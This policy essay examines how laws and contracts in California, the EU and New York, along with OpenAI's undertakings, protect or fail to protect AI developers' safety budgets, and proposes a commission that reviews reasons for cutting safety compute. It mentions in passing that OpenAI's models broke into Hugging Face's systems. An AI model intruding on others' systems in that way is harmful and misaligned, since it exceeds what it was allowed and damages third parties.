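In 2026, California began requiring large AI developers to publish their reasons when they change their safety policies, and the European Union gained the power to fine developers that neglect serious risks from their models. A commission on safety budgets could build on these laws, though neither protects a budget the way Canada protects judges' pay.

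### California's duty to justify changes

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

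The framework must cover ten subjects, including tests for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors and the company's plans for responding to incidents, but it doesn't have to cover the size of the safety budget.

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a material modification. The law also doesn't specify what the justification must contain.

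Suppose a developer's framework promises 2,000 chips for safety testing, and on 1 March managers give all of them to a customer for three weeks. If the company leaves the framework unchanged, it breaks the law. If it amends the framework that day, it has until 31 March to publish the change and its reason. By then the customer has finished with the chips, and managers can choose an explanation already knowing how the decision turned out.

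Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. In the example, the customer gets about a million chip-hours, worth about $3 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. The company would therefore gain more than it lost even if it were certain to pay the maximum for one violation.

The attorney general also can do little about a poor reason. The state can sue a developer that publishes no justification, or one that makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a justification such as "changed business needs" would usually be true. The attorney general might argue that a justification this empty doesn't make a "compliant document", as the penalty section requires, but the Act gives a court no standard for deciding that. It also doesn't provide for sending the decision back to the company.

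A developer may also remove trade secrets from what it publishes, and it could easily call its compute figures a trade secret. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A reviewer with access to that version could compare the company's original reason with later events.

An earlier draft of the law would have required outside auditors to check every year, from 2030, whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law does not require these audits. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, reports that OpenAI later wrote to California's governor to call for independent audits and other stronger rules, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An auditor could have checked whether the 2,000 chips were available in March, but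 not whether 2,000 were enough.

### Which employees can report a cut

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of a critical safety incident. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is violating the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

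Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. A complaint about missing chips could therefore reach officers and directors without going through the manager who took them.

A tester could use these protections if the company released a model without running a test it had promised in its framework. A researcher working on the dangers of future models would have a weaker case, because taking chips away from a long-term project may not violate the framework or create a specific danger. The Act would also have done little for the people who told Kahn about OpenAI's compute shortages, since it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

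### The EU's rule on staff, money and compute

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. A voluntary code of practice, completed in 2025, gives them a way to comply. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

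The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code contains the clearest duty to fund safety in any of these laws. Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The resources must include staff, money, compute and access to information, and must be "appropriate" for the risks, which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing them, whether through best practice or newer methods.

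An appendix adds that teams testing models need enough compute for long runs, simultaneous runs and repeat tests, as well as enough staff and engineering support. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including design and analysis. A team that reserved chips for three weeks and received only four days of compute could make a strong complaint under these provisions.

The code sets no amount and does not prohibit cuts. A developer that halves a team's allocation from 5,000 chips to 2,500 still complies if 2,500 is appropriate. Measure 8.2 therefore resembles Canada's undefined minimum salary more than its commission process. It also gives weaker protection to research on future models, because it covers people responsible for risks from the company's own models. The Superalignment team could have relied on it less than a team testing a model before release could.

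Under the code, a company can meet one of the conditions for a proper division of responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put research and safety under one vice president doesn't fit well with this, but OpenAI could give the monitoring role to someone else or show in another way that it has divided responsibilities properly.

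### What the EU can see, and what it can do

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report that includes a description of the resources it gave its internal evaluation teams. If the signatory updates its safety framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and give reasons for any failure to do so.

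These rules could reveal a safety cut, but they don't expressly require a company to explain it. A company must record "key decisions" about managing systemic risk and show the record to the AI Office on request. Moving chips away from a safety test might count as a key decision, but the company could argue that it was ordinary scheduling. The public would probably never see the record, because companies need to publish only summaries, which can omit sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

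Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Unlike California's penalty, a fine of that size could outweigh the gain from taking a safety team's chips.

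The Commission enforces the Act, so it would have to link a shortage of staff or compute to a breach of the Act's duties on systemic risk. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and a company discuss the company's practices. These discussions can correct a problem faster than a lawsuit. They also resemble the private bargaining that Canada forbids between judges and governments, although the company negotiates with its regulator, not its safety team.

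The AI Office would need enough experts to judge whether a test would still work with half as many chips. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected the rules on systemic risk to cover about 5 to 15 companies, so a unit that large could examine each one fairly closely.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal policy

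New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, as Davis Polk explains. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, so it will probably also require developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, as SB 53 does. Law firms' summaries of the act mention no duty to fund safety.

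Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The lower penalties give a developer little reason to protect an expensive safety budget.

Unlike California, New York will also have a new office with the power to write detailed rules, within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The department might be able to specify what a justification must contain, but requiring a minimum safety budget would be a much larger step and might exceed its powers.

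No federal statute appears to require developers to fund safety work or justify cutting it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, but a federal statute or a successful court challenge could override all or part of that law, so a scheme that depended on a single state's law would be vulnerable.

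Federal regulators can also use older laws. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, as part of a consumer protection investigation. The agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include one that advertised safety work it wasn't doing. But this wouldn't require a company to explain an ordinary cut to its safety budget.

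### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI made several binding promises in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. To do this, it needed no objection from the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's terms and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

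On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing that Delaware law otherwise requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. For example, the board couldn't put a paying customer ahead of a safety test for the sake of revenue.

That protection depends on whether allocating chips counts as a "safety issue". Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Managers can also make most decisions about chips without asking the directors.

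One promise requires the company to give the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much it needs, the Foundation's board decides. In Canada, by contrast, the government that pays the judges has the final say.

The Foundation's safety committee could use this right to ask for engineers who would check the company's tests, but the promise doesn't cover the company's own safety teams. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial board. *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the text contains no such duty. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agreement on support is private, so outsiders can't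 tell what the committee has requested or received.

The committee has used its other powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody at the company had resisted. This suggests that an internal reviewer can have some effect, though the testimony doesn't show whether the committee has ever questioned a safety team's budget.

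OpenAI must also report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. It had not published the first report when Not For Private Gain completed its review. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to give figures on safety staff or compute, or to explain why it reduced them. Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, so the state could ask about a cut if it learned of one.

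Under the memorandum, California can hire experts when it reviews certain major changes, such as a change of control, and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost. A commission that reviews safety budgets could copy this arrangement. It would need expert help because few public officials can judge how many chips a safety test requires.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026. OpenAI is not listed, but in June 2026 it filed preliminary paperwork that would allow it to go public (AP, 2026). US securities law requires a listed company to describe its business, its main risks and known trends that could affect its results. It must also report how many people it employs and any other "material" information about its workforce, which generally means information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

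The law doesn't separately require a company to disclose its safety budget. A company would have to reveal a cut if leaving it out would make a required disclosure materially incomplete, for example because the cut was likely to delay an important product, but it wouldn't have to defend the decision. Investors might never learn of a cut that increased the danger to the public but didn't threaten the company's finances.

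Securities law is stricter once a company makes a specific claim. Suppose a developer tells investors that it devotes 10 percent of its research compute to safety after it has already cut the share to 3 percent. If the difference is material, investors could sue and the Securities and Exchange Commission could take action. A developer that has never given a figure faces much less legal risk if it stays silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission unless it makes a statement by the company misleading.

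Vague promises such as "safety is our priority" are also hard to challenge, because courts often treat them as too general for investors to rely on. A published safety budget would give investors something specific to test.

### The laws compared

| Instrument | Must the developer provide resources? | Must it give a reason? | Is the reason public? | Who can find it inadequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
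| SB 53 | No | Yes, for a material change to its framework | Yes, with redactions | California's attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading reason, but has no clear power over a weak one |
| EU code | Yes, "appropriate" staff, money and compute | Yes, for changing or not following its framework, but not expressly for a budget cut | At most in summary | The European Commission |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Apparently not | Probably, as in California | Probably | New York's attorney general and financial regulator, within limits still to be settled |
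| Executive order of December 2025 | No | No | – | – |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Yes, but only to the Foundation | No | No reason required, only an annual report on the mission | The attorneys general can enforce the promises, but have no reason to review |
| US securities law | No | No | No reason required, only material facts | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission can challenge misleading statements |

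### Two published explanations under the Bodner test

The closest example of a developer justifying a looser safety commitment came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons. SB 53 was already in force, but it required a justification only if the promise was part of Anthropic's framework under the Act. Anthropic's explanation was much fuller than a phrase like "changed business needs", but it relied on a forecast of how rivals would behave, and a Canadian court would expect evidence for that forecast.

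OpenAI's explanation of 18 August 2026 is better supported. The company said it would adopt new safeguards and update its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and evaluations suggesting that its Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber risk. Both reasons concern safety, and Hugging Face had independently reported the break-in, so the explanation would probably pass the first two parts of the test.

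OpenAI would have more trouble with the third part, which is whether it respected the process as a whole. Not For Private Gain points out that the company had planned to update the policy before any model reached the critical level, but was updating it afterwards. A Canadian court might still excuse this, because the company was strengthening its safeguards and had slowed its training in the meantime.

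Neither company was explaining a cut to its safety staff or compute, and neither was responding to an independent recommendation, so these cases offer little evidence about how a developer would defend the kind of decision a commission would review.

### What the existing laws leave out

A developer can comply with all these laws without publishing a safety budget. Without a published figure, outsiders can't identify a cut, and no independent body recommends what the figure should be. Nobody has to record a reason when managers move computing chips away from safety work. The European Commission could object if too few remained, but it would judge whether the remaining resources were appropriate, not whether the company had a good reason for reducing them.

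A developer could fill part of the gap by writing its safety budget into its framework. California's SB 53 would then require it to follow that budget or publish a justification for a material change, and the EU code would require it to send the AI Office the unredacted framework. But SB 53 also discourages this, because the state can enforce each promise a developer adds.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, suggests how companies may respond to these laws. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk. The new framework also says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its evaluations, while the older one commits the company to working with third parties. OpenAI has continued to use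 the older framework, and paused some of Astra's training in August. But if OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the older framework, California can't fine it for failing to follow the new one.

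## An adapted rule for safety budgets, worked through

A developer could supply most of what the existing laws leave out by signing a contract with an outside body. Under the contract, a commission would recommend the safety budget, managers would either follow the recommendation or record their reason for departing from it, and a reviewer could reject that reason. If the developer had to give a year's notice to end the contract, its board couldn't drop the rule as soon as it wanted the chips for other work. The deadlines and thresholds suggested here are guesses, and a developer that tried them would probably need to adjust several.

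### Who sits on the commission

The Supreme Court of Canada requires a salary commission to be representative of both sides. A developer's managers could nominate one of three members, as Canada's minister of justice does. The safety team has no association to choose a nominee for it, so the team would have to elect one. The ballot would have to be secret because managers decide the team's pay.

Neither side represents the people outside the company whom the rule is meant to protect, so someone else should choose the chair. Anthropic could ask its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a company without such a body could ask a state attorney general. No commissioner should own shares in a developer.

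A government could appoint all three members instead. This would make the commission more independent of the company but less independent of politicians. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, warns that a government could use judgments about risk to punish a company it dislikes.

The developer should also pay for the safety team to prepare its case, as Ottawa pays most of the judges' costs. A commission that cost $3 million would add only about a tenth of one percent to the annual cost of 100,000 chips, which is about $2.6 billion at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

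### What the commission sees and what it recommends

The commission needs to know how many chips the safety team received, which of its requests managers refused, how many posts are empty and which tests are coming up. Larsen and Dean propose that developers log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, the type of work and the person who ran it. They think auditors who took extra precautions against cheating could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error at a company with 100,000 chips could be 6,000 chips, enough to hide a large cut to a safety team with 8,000. The commission should therefore also ask the team for its own records of how many chips it received.

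Anthropic has already accepted this kind of access in principle. It plans to let outside evaluators see systems and data comparable to those its internal risk assessment teams have.

The commission could recommend a share of the company's compute, a fixed amount of compute, or a list of safety work. A share grows with the company, but the safety team can't check it without knowing the company's total. The team can easily check a fixed amount, but in a fast-growing company it soon becomes too small. A list of work is closest to what the public cares about, but it would leave out research that nobody had thought of when the commission wrote the list.

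No single measure of compute covers everything a safety team does. Anthropic has pointed out that safety research often needs far less compute than training a leading model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), so the share of compute spent on safety research doesn't show the company's whole safety effort.

The best choice is probably an amount of compute and a number of staff, plus a short list of tests that the company must finish before releasing a model. The compute would rise every quarter in line with the company's total compute, as judges' salaries rise with a wage index. It would not fall automatically if the total shrank, so managers who wanted a reduction would have to give a reason.

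The commission should report every six months, because a yearly recommendation could be badly out of date before the next one. It also needs a way to meet early. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. The commission could, for example, meet automatically when a test shows that a model could help build a weapon.

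### What counts as a departure, and when chips can move

Managers would have 30 days to accept the recommendation or depart from it. If they accepted it, they would still have to record a reason for any later cut.

The rule needs a threshold, because a safety team's use of chips changes every day. A reasonable one is a loss of more than 5 percent of the recommended compute, averaged over any four weeks. For a team with 8,000 chips, that is 400 chips, or about 269,000 chip-hours in four weeks. The average would show the loss even if a company took the chips between two quarterly reports and returned them before the second. Delaying a listed test by more than a week would also count as a departure, as would leaving more than 5 percent of safety posts empty for 60 days.

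Lending idle chips should not count if the safety team can get them back within a day. Without this exception, the team might run pointless jobs to avoid losing chips it would need later.

A company could file its reason for a cut after moving the chips, before moving them, or early enough for the reviewer to rule first. Filing afterwards is most convenient for managers, but it lets them learn how the decision turned out before explaining it. Cuts of 10 percent or less could go ahead as soon as managers file a reason. For a larger cut, the chips should stay where they are for up to five business days while the reviewer decides. If the reviewer misses the deadline, managers can move the chips.

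A one-week wait to move 3,000 chips holds up about 504,000 chip-hours, worth about $1.5 million at $3 each. In a real emergency, such as an attack on its systems, a company should be able to move chips immediately if it files a reason within a day. This exception should expire after two weeks.

### Who judges the reason, and what the public learns

The commission shouldn't review departures from its own advice, because it would be tempted to reject any reason for disagreeing with it. A committee of the company's directors would know the business well, but the managers it reviewed would also be its main source of information. A court would be independent but slow. A small panel made up of technical experts and a retired judge could rule within days. It would ask the three questions in the Bodner test and would not decide how many chips the safety team should have.

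If the panel rejected a reason in time, the chips would stay with the safety team. Delay would therefore help the team, whereas in Canada it helps a government that has refused judges a raise.

A company that had already moved the chips would have to return them within two days and replace the lost chip-hours, plus half as many again. If it took 3,000 chips for four weeks, it would have to give the team 3,000 extra chips for six weeks. If a listed test had lost time, the company would have to hold the model back until the test was finished. The outside body could ask a court to enforce these terms as an ordinary contract, and courts enforce contracts more readily than they second-guess directors. The arrangement would still depend on that body being willing to sue.

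Every quarter, the company should publish its safety staffing and compute. It should also publish the size and length of each departure from the rule, the reason for it and the panel's ruling. It could leave out customers' names and the details of dangerous tests.

Parts of this already exist. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, includes a public log of changes. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of some experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved the resources to a broader effort to strengthen its security, which it expected to do more for safety in the near term.

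This is a fairly good recorded reason. Anthropic published it before the deadline passed, named the work that lost resources and the work that gained them, and set a new date. It didn't say how many people or how much compute it had moved, so an outsider could check little apart from the date. The decision was also easy to defend, because the resources went from one safety project to another.

### Three reasons for taking 3,000 chips

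Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, a small number by current standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The commission recommends 8,000 chips and 300 staff for safety, and the managers accept. Of the remaining chips, 45,000 serve customers and 47,000 go to research on making models more capable. In month five, the managers want to move 3,000 of the safety team's chips to serving customers, a cut of 37.5 percent.

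The managers first write that "priorities have shifted". The panel can reject this within an hour because it doesn't mention the recommendation, contains no facts and would justify a cut of any size. It is equivalent to a Canadian government stating that judges' pay is "adequate". The chips stay with the safety team, and the managers can try again.

Their second attempt is a forecast. Existing customers have increased their use faster than the company expected and will need 48,000 chips for the next eight weeks. A supplier will then deliver 10,000 new chips. The managers promise to return the 3,000 chips that day and to lend the safety team 2,000 more for the following twelve weeks, which would replace all the compute the team had lost. They predict that one research project will finish three weeks late but that no listed test will be delayed.

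The panel can compare this forecast with the company's usage records, its earlier forecasts and the supplier's contract. The managers have also named the work that would suffer. The Supreme Court of Canada similarly expects governments to show in their reasons that they have considered the judicial office.

The managers have not explained why the chips should come from safety rather than from capability research, which has almost six times as many. Gan's model, which allows a rough comparison, assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of their share of compute. Cutting that share from 8 to 5 percent would slow their learning by about 12 percent. Taking the 3,000 chips from capability research would slow that research by only about 3 percent.

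These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, and progress in safety and progress in capability aren't measured in the same units. A real test may also need a minimum number of chips, so losing 3,000 could stop it completely. But the comparison is enough to require an answer from the managers, who might reply that a training run is two weeks from completion and would have to start again if interrupted. The Bodner test doesn't require the least harmful option, so the panel should accept a sensible answer even if it would have chosen differently. The second reason passes because this answer is sensible.

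If the delivery is late and the managers want to keep the chips, they must file a new reason. The panel can then consider that their last forecast was wrong.

The managers support their third reason with records showing that the safety team used only 55 percent of its chips over the past ten weeks. On average, 4,400 chips were busy and 3,600 were idle. The same work would occupy 88 percent of 5,000 chips. This looks like the strongest of the three reasons, because it suggests that the company can serve its customers without harming safety work.

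The average could be misleading, however. Suppose the team used all 8,000 chips during three weeks of testing and about 2,860 in each of the other seven. With only 5,000 chips, it would have been 3,000 short in each busy week and lost about a fifth of its work. The panel therefore needs weekly records and the team's schedule for the next few months. If the next round of tests is ten weeks away, the managers can borrow the chips until then.

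The panel also needs to know why the chips were idle. If managers had filled only 240 of the 300 recommended posts, the team may have had too few people to run the experiments. Managers would then be using one departure from the recommendations to justify another, and their reason for the cut should fail the third part of the Bodner test, which looks at the process as a whole. If the team was fully staffed and had no plans for the chips, the cut should stand, and the commission should consider a smaller budget in its next report.

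### Whether commercial need can justify a cut

A panel that never accepted commercial need would be stricter than Canadian law is on judges' pay, though one could argue for this because the rule is meant to resist commercial pressure. When Ottawa refused judges an extra raise in 2025, it relied partly on competing expenses. It pointed out that its new defence spending included large pay rises for the armed forces and argued that it could not regard these expenses as "entirely discretionary".

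A government's competing expenses are supposed to serve the public, while a developer that serves more customers mainly benefits its owners and those customers, so the comparison supports a narrower version of the argument for companies. A developer still needs revenue to pay for safety work, and customers may rely on its models for important work, such as managing a hospital's records. Banning commercial reasons entirely would also make managers more likely to invent other reasons.

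The panel could accept commercial need as a reason to borrow chips for a fixed period, but not to take them permanently. A permanent cut should wait for the commission's next report, which is never more than six months away. Commercial need should also never excuse a company from finishing a listed test before releasing a model, because the company can delay the release instead.

Managers could try to create the need by selling capacity they don't have and then arguing that the contract leaves them no choice. The panel should therefore ask whether the company signed the contract after accepting the safety budget. If it did, its own decision caused the shortage. Ottawa could answer a similar objection by pointing out that it had promised the defence spending to its allies, but a company can choose to sell less.

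### Harder cases

Suppose a competitor releases a better model and managers want the 3,000 chips to speed up work on their own. They may sincerely believe that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead. Anthropic's policy already allows similar reasoning, but requires extra approval. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger the company's model adds to what already exists.

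The launch is easy to verify, but it is hardly unexpected. Rivals release models every few months, so the commission would have known one was likely when it set the budget. The panel should accept this reason only if something about the launch was surprising, and only for a few weeks. A faster release also makes the safety team's work more urgent, so the managers would have to explain how the team could finish its tests with fewer chips.

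A developer that is about to run out of money can reasonably cut every department. If it cuts them all by 30 percent, safety falls to 5,600 chips. The panel should accept this almost automatically, as a Canadian court would accept a general pay cut. But Gan notes that one leading developer buys most of its compute under commitments lasting several years. Taking chips from safety saves such a company no money unless it can sell the freed capacity to someone else. At $3 per chip-hour, selling the capacity of 3,000 chips would bring in about $6.5 million a month, against a monthly compute bill of $216 million.

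The company should have to show that the cut would raise money and that it is close to insolvency, for example with an auditor's statement that it has less than three months' cash. Laying off safety staff should require a separate reason, because a company can return chips to safety work in a day but may need a year to rebuild a team.

Managers could relabel product work as safety work by leaving all 8,000 chips in the safety budget but using 3,000 of them to make a product follow instructions more reliably. To prevent this, the commission should keep its definition of safety work unchanged for six months at a time and count mixed-purpose work separately.

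For disputed projects, the panel could require the company to publish its code and results, a test the AI Futures Project suggests. A company that secretly used chips reserved for safety to improve its products would then pay for all the research and share the benefits with its competitors. But researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's newest systems, because publication would reveal how those systems work. Some safety results, such as ways to get past a filter on weapons questions, are also too dangerous to publish. The test would therefore work better for occasional disputes than for the whole safety budget.

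**A merged team.** Suppose the company divides the 300 safety staff among five product departments, and each person now spends only 60 percent of their time on safety. The company then has the equivalent of 180 safety staff. The rule should count the hours and chips used for safety, whatever the company calls the team, so this would be a departure even though all 300 people still work there.

The staff should also keep their right to elect a commissioner. The simplest way is to give a vote to everyone who held a safety post when the commission last reported. Otherwise, managers could reorganize the safety teams so that no one was eligible to vote.

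A company's reason for a cut may be too sensitive to publish. It may need the chips to repair a security flaw that attackers could exploit if they learned of it, or to prepare for a merger it has not announced. The panel should read the full reason in private, and the company should immediately publish the cut's size and expected length and say that it is withholding the explanation. It should publish the explanation within a year unless the panel agrees that doing so would still be harmful.

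Anthropic does something similar with its roadmap. It publishes a version with sensitive passages removed and gives the complete text to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust. If a company gives a reason to the whole staff rather than to the panel alone, an employee who knows it is false can speak up. Sharing it that widely also increases the risk of a leak, so a company might limit the most sensitive reasons to the panel and a few safety staff. If more than one departure in four had a secret reason, the commission should investigate.

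### A fixed quota

A company could avoid most of this procedure by reserving a fixed share for safety. In a May 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. At the invented developer, research and safety together use 55,000 chips, so a third would be more than 18,000, over twice what the commission recommended.

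The two figures cover slightly different work. The article's list includes reducing bias in AI systems and helping society withstand misuse, which go beyond a safety budget as defined here. Its figure also concerns money in general, not only compute.

No leading developer appears to have adopted the one-third target. The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026 was less than a fifth of that target, though spending on staff could narrow the gap. Later proposals have started lower. The AI Futures Project would begin with a legal minimum of about 5 percent of all compute for safety research that companies publish, then raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the rule worked. It chose a low starting point so that there would be little harm even if companies used all the reserved compute to improve their models' capabilities.

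The main advantage of a quota is that it leaves much less to argue about, because a company either met the figure or didn't. The AI Futures Project adds that corruption is easier to catch under a quota than under a rule that depends on an assessor's judgment, as the Bodner test does. A company also can't satisfy a quota by having its lawyers write good reasons for missing it.

But someone still has to choose the number, and a bad number stays in force until someone changes it. A quota of a third might force a company to invent safety projects to fill it, while one of 5 percent might be far too low for a dangerous model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies shouldn't change a good policy for a bad reason, but that they need to be able to revise their policies for good reasons. It adds that rigid promises can tie a company to something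 that turns out not to help safety. The commission's rule is meant to separate good reasons from bad ones, though it will sometimes fail.

IFP, a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources to safer work or to wider use of existing models. Companies would not have to set aside a standing share of resources, so they would avoid paying for safety work before anyone knows it is needed. However, a company can't assemble an experienced team on the day its model crosses the threshold.

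A low quota could work alongside a commission. If the developer reserved 5 percent of its compute for safety, it could not cut the safety team below 5,000 chips for any reason. Managers could still ask for the 3,000 chips above that level. The quota would limit the damage if the panel accepted a bad reason, and the commission could recommend much more than the minimum when the risks required it.

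### Binding awards and outside money

Under a binding award, an arbitrator would hear both sides and set the budget for six months, and managers could not refuse it. In one version, which American baseball uses for players' salaries, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one. The less reasonable figure is likely to lose, so both sides have an incentive to be reasonable. If the safety team asked for 20,000 chips and managers offered 7,000, for example, the team would probably lose.

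Binding awards would protect safety better than recorded reasons, provided the arbitrator understood the work. But they would also give an outsider control over resources that the company might need to survive, and few developers would agree to that voluntarily. They are best suited to tests before a release, where the arbitrator would only have to decide whether the company has provided enough compute to complete them. A mistake would usually delay the company by a few weeks.

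Outside funding keeps managers from taking chips back, because the money never belongs to them. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet part of their minimum by donating compute to independent safety organizations. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. A 1 percent tax on the invented developer's compute spending would raise about $26 million a year, enough to run 1,000 chips.

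Independent researchers could use this money to study future dangers, the kind of work that product deadlines most easily push aside. They couldn't replace the company's own testers without access to its unreleased models. The company might also cut its internal safety budget because outsiders were now doing some of the work, so a commission would still have to watch that budget. If the company took 1,000 chips from its own team for every 1,000 it donated, the total for safety research would stay the same.

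### One commission for several developers

Few experts understand safety research and have no financial interest in a developer, so several companies might want to share a commission. It could apply the same definition of safety work to all of them and notice if one company had half as many testers as its competitors for a similar model. A company would also find it easier to accept a large safety budget if its rivals had to consider one too.

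In the United States, sharing a commission could expose AI developers to an antitrust lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the call the same day. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms customers, who get less for their money.

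Safety budgets could lead to a similar claim. Suppose three developers with 100,000 chips each would have used 5 percent of them for safety, but they promise one another to follow a shared commission that recommends 8 percent. Together, they would move 9,000 chips away from products and capability research. Subscribers could argue that the developers had agreed to offer them less.

According to Huamani, the plaintiffs complain that the companies tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so a developer that set up its own commission would be safer from this complaint. The right to depart would also help, because a company that can reject a recommendation has not promised its rivals anything.

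A shared commission could reduce the antitrust risk by signing a separate contract with each developer and giving each one its own recommendation. It shouldn't tell any of them what the others spend or plan to release, because rivals can make an illegal agreement through an intermediary without meeting. It might have to delay its public figures or combine them, which would make the published record less useful. Even with these precautions, a company's lawyers might advise against joining.

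Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think the companies needed to wait for an exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for an exemption or regulation. A law requiring every large developer to have a commission would be safer still, since companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with one another. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, so for now a developer that wants to try the rule would do best to start alone.
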